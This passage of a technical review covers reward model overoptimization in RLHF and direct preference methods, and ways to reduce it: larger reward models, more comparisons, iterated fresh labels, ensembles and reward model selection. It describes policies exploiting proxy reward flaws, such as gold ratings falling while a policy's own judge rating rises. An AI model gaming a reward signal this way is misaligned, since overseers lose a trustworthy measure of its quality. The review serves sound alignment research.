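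Labeling new responses corrects the proxy more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the proxy on preferences from every round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores on responses generated during optimization.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how reliably a reward scored a policy's answers as the policy changed during training. They trained a 1.7B model on math problems for 100 steps, rewarding each answer with a much larger judge model's estimate of the probability that it was correct. Across 25,600 answers, the estimates differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, and the gap between reward and truth stayed stable during training. But in a run restricted to problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 28%, while 17%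 of answers were correct.

The overconfidence on hard problems is a measured failure to generalize, but it came from a change in the problems, not from heavy optimization. The stable result on the ordinary problems is weak evidence about how small proxies behave, because the run was short and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

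Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, both measured against a reference policy. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and seven penalty strengths. They measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

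With each method, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, the 6.9B models often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to this decline, and at 6.9B its quality fell little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is not a reason to prefer their formula.

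In ordinary RLHF, the policy produces new responses during training, and the proxy may overrate them. Here, training uses a fixed set of pairs and no model scores new responses, so this cannot happen. But the policy also acts as an implicit reward model, in which the reward for a response is the penalty strength times log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the reference policy. If this implicit reward generalizes badly, so does the policy.

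Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss that constrains the policy too little. The training pairs cover a tiny share of possible responses, and many policies can fit them equally well. Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, once with A preferred and once with B preferred. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two have equal implicit rewards. With a uniform reference policy, this only requires A and B to be equally probable, even if the policy gives nearly all its probability to a third response that nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

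Misgeneralization can therefore occur without a separate proxy, but the similar curves do not prove that the two settings share a cause. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve but did not remove the fall in quality, so length was not the only feature involved.

The implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences also had little or no correlation with the policy's quality for DPO and SLiC, and the weak correlation for IPO came entirely from differences in model size. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for such a mismatch. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret when the distribution of responses shifts. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy.

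Average error on training data depends mostly on common responses. If the initial policy gives a bad response once in a million times, overrating that response by 10 points adds only 0.00001 to the average absolute error. If the policy learns to give that response every time, the average error becomes 10 points. The theorem shows that low training error does not guarantee low error after optimization, but it does not show how often real reward models contain such errors or how easily optimization finds them.

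## Reducing overoptimization with larger reward models, more data and fresh labels

Developers can optimize further against a larger reward model before quality falls. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy reward model, the fitted coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, so larger proxies did better only because their β was lower.

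A lower β makes the gold score peak later and higher. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. Because the trend is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in size lowers β by about the same amount. The trend cannot continue forever, because β would reach zero, at which point the gold score would never fall.

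*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar benefit for judges, which are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The policies learned from these verdicts through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The gold model then compared the policies' stories, and the authors converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. With judges that answered directly, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B judge raised the average rating of a 4B policy's five best snapshots from 1,467 to 1,630, so a reward model larger than the policy can still be worthwhile. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

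### Larger policies

The gold scores of Gao and colleagues' 1.2B and 6B policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner. With the same 12M proxy, the 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, while the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies. A 3B proxy gave similar results. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may only imitate the human demonstrations better at the start, and not optimize the reward any harder. They tested only two policy sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

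The story-writing results are more mixed. With a 4B judge that reasoned first, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at about step 320, and two smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the run, though the 8B policy's peak was the highest. With a 4B judge that answered directly, larger policies reached higher ratings. These peaks are measured in training steps, so the 8B policy may have peaked early only because it changed more per step, which would not contradict the earlier result about KL divergence.

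### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models of all sizes barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold with substantially less data, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

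They also checked whether the small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score after optimization. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps but lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

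Repeated passes are sometimes useful. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list the 18 best models they trained themselves, and eight of these were trained on their data twice. Their models started from much stronger language models, which may explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues compared the validation losses of many proxies with the gold scores from best-of-1,000 and found only weak evidence that validation loss alone determines how well a proxy withstands optimization. If it did, as they had hoped, developers could compensate for a small reward model with more data, or for scarce data with a larger model.

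### A scaling law for data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues instead propose that the achievable gain in gold score grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

In their theoretical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons and then picks a suitable response. However it uses the data, its average gain over the initial policy is at most

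σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget of K nats lets the policy choose among roughly e^K responses, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM, however large its budget.

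A policy can come close to this bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full order. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same law holds for noisy labels, because each response's share of wins gives nearly the right order.

The returns to data diminish quickly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of about 37% for 500 times as much data. The theory also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats.

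Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70B gold model and proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the 0.6B proxy, linear fits to these peaks had an R² of 0.992 in √log M, 0.990 in log M, 0.803 in √M and 0.571 in M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √log M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √log M.

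The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weak evidence for the square root, because log M only doubles over this range and a square root is nearly linear over a doubling. Each fit also had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment tested the shape of the law, not the size of the bound. With at most 8,192 samples per prompt, the KL divergence stayed below about 8 nats. If p were 1, the KL limit would be tighter from about 1,500 comparisons upward, and the bound would not predict the further gains from data.

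Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the gain may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. Reweighting sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results, but no policies were trained.

### Fresh labels

More comparisons of the initial policy's responses do not show the reward model what the optimized policy will write. Developers can instead work in rounds. They optimize the policy for a while, collect labels on its new responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each. One round gains

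(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k),

and k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The first term is the gold score after a single round of length d, so the fresh labels add βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the gold score is about 1.4 after one round of length d and about 3.2 after four rounds of length d/4.

The derivation makes the strong assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, each round repeats the full gain of the first, so four rounds make the peak four times as distant and four times as high. The formula also predicts that splitting a fixed distance into more rounds increases the gain without limit, because its slope is infinite at zero distance. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, and they left testing it to later work.

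*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes a four-round experiment with a 410M policy, a 7B gold model and proxies with 70M or 160M parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled them. The authors then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They got the best results by training each proxy on the pooled labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its initial state. The gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but stayed positive even at high KL divergence in the fourth. The improvement flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

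Pooling gives the proxy more labels as well as fresher ones. Fresher labels help on their own, since proxies trained only on the latest labels did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with no more data. Pooling worked even better, probably because the last proxy had four times as many labels.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, worked worst. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The authors attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy's weights before and after training gave steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimized runs did not recover.

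This result does not refute the βd log k prediction, which divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds. Here every round had the full number of steps, and the early rounds went well past the peak. But the experiment does show that a new reward model may not repair a policy that has already overoptimized, a risk the formula does not include. Developers therefore need to stop each round early or return to an earlier policy.

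### Ensembles

An older remedy, proposed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needs no new labels. It trains several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The experiments used five proxy models and a 7B gold model, with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers. The ensemble's score was the mean of the five proxy scores, their minimum, or their mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

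Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one model overrates it. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. The second also scores higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the first response's scores have a variance of 4, so its score drops from 3 to 1, while the second's stays at 2.5.

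For best-of-n with 44M-parameter proxy reward models, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, even with noisy labels. The mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model for noisy labels and about 30% higher for labels without noise. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

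An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. These five models had the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with reward models from different pretraining runs suggests that models with the same pretraining share many errors.

The four-round study also tested ensembles of the proxies from successive rounds. With 70M proxies, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest proxy alone, and did worse than pooling the labels. With 160M proxies, taking either the mean or the minimum score performed almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Pooling is the better default when labels from earlier rounds are available, since it only lengthens the training of one reward model, whereas an ensemble requires running several throughout policy training.

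### Choosing a reward model

Choosing the reward model with the best validation loss or accuracy can fail, because these scores don't always predict how well a reward model withstands optimization. In the story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than direct judges did, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings. The direct judges' advantage averaged 126 points across all eight comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of them.

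The same happened within a single judge's training. A 4B reasoning judge trained a better policy when it had been trained for 250 steps, with an accuracy of 79.2%, than when it had been trained for 300 steps, with an accuracy of 82.3%. In another run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell by 301 points.

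These results do not show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was itself a direct judge, so it may have favored policies trained with similar models. When a different direct judge compared the best outputs, it preferred those from policies trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line. The gold ratings are therefore a doubtful measure of writing quality. The results still show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories can fail to predict the outcome of training, even when the model that supplied the labels rates that outcome.

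*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives another reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between their scores. A response's probability rises more when its score is further above the policy's average. If all of the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even when the ranking is perfect. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long.

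To test this, they compressed the differences between a gold model's scores without changing the ranking. With a 2.8B policy, this perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate proxies, none of which ranked more than 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the one they built to have low variance.

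Reward variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves, and accuracy affects how far it can improve. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was trained on a proxy instead of the gold model itself. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so variance does not matter and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

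Results from public reward models fit this distinction. Malik and colleagues measured how often 113 reward models picked the correct response out of four, then used each model to choose the best of 16 responses on standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for PPO. The four-response benchmark identified the weakest of these, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on it trained about equally good policies.

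Malik and colleagues found that PPO results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. They therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model. The study reported only the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so its results show which reward models help a policy improve but not which ones delay overoptimization.
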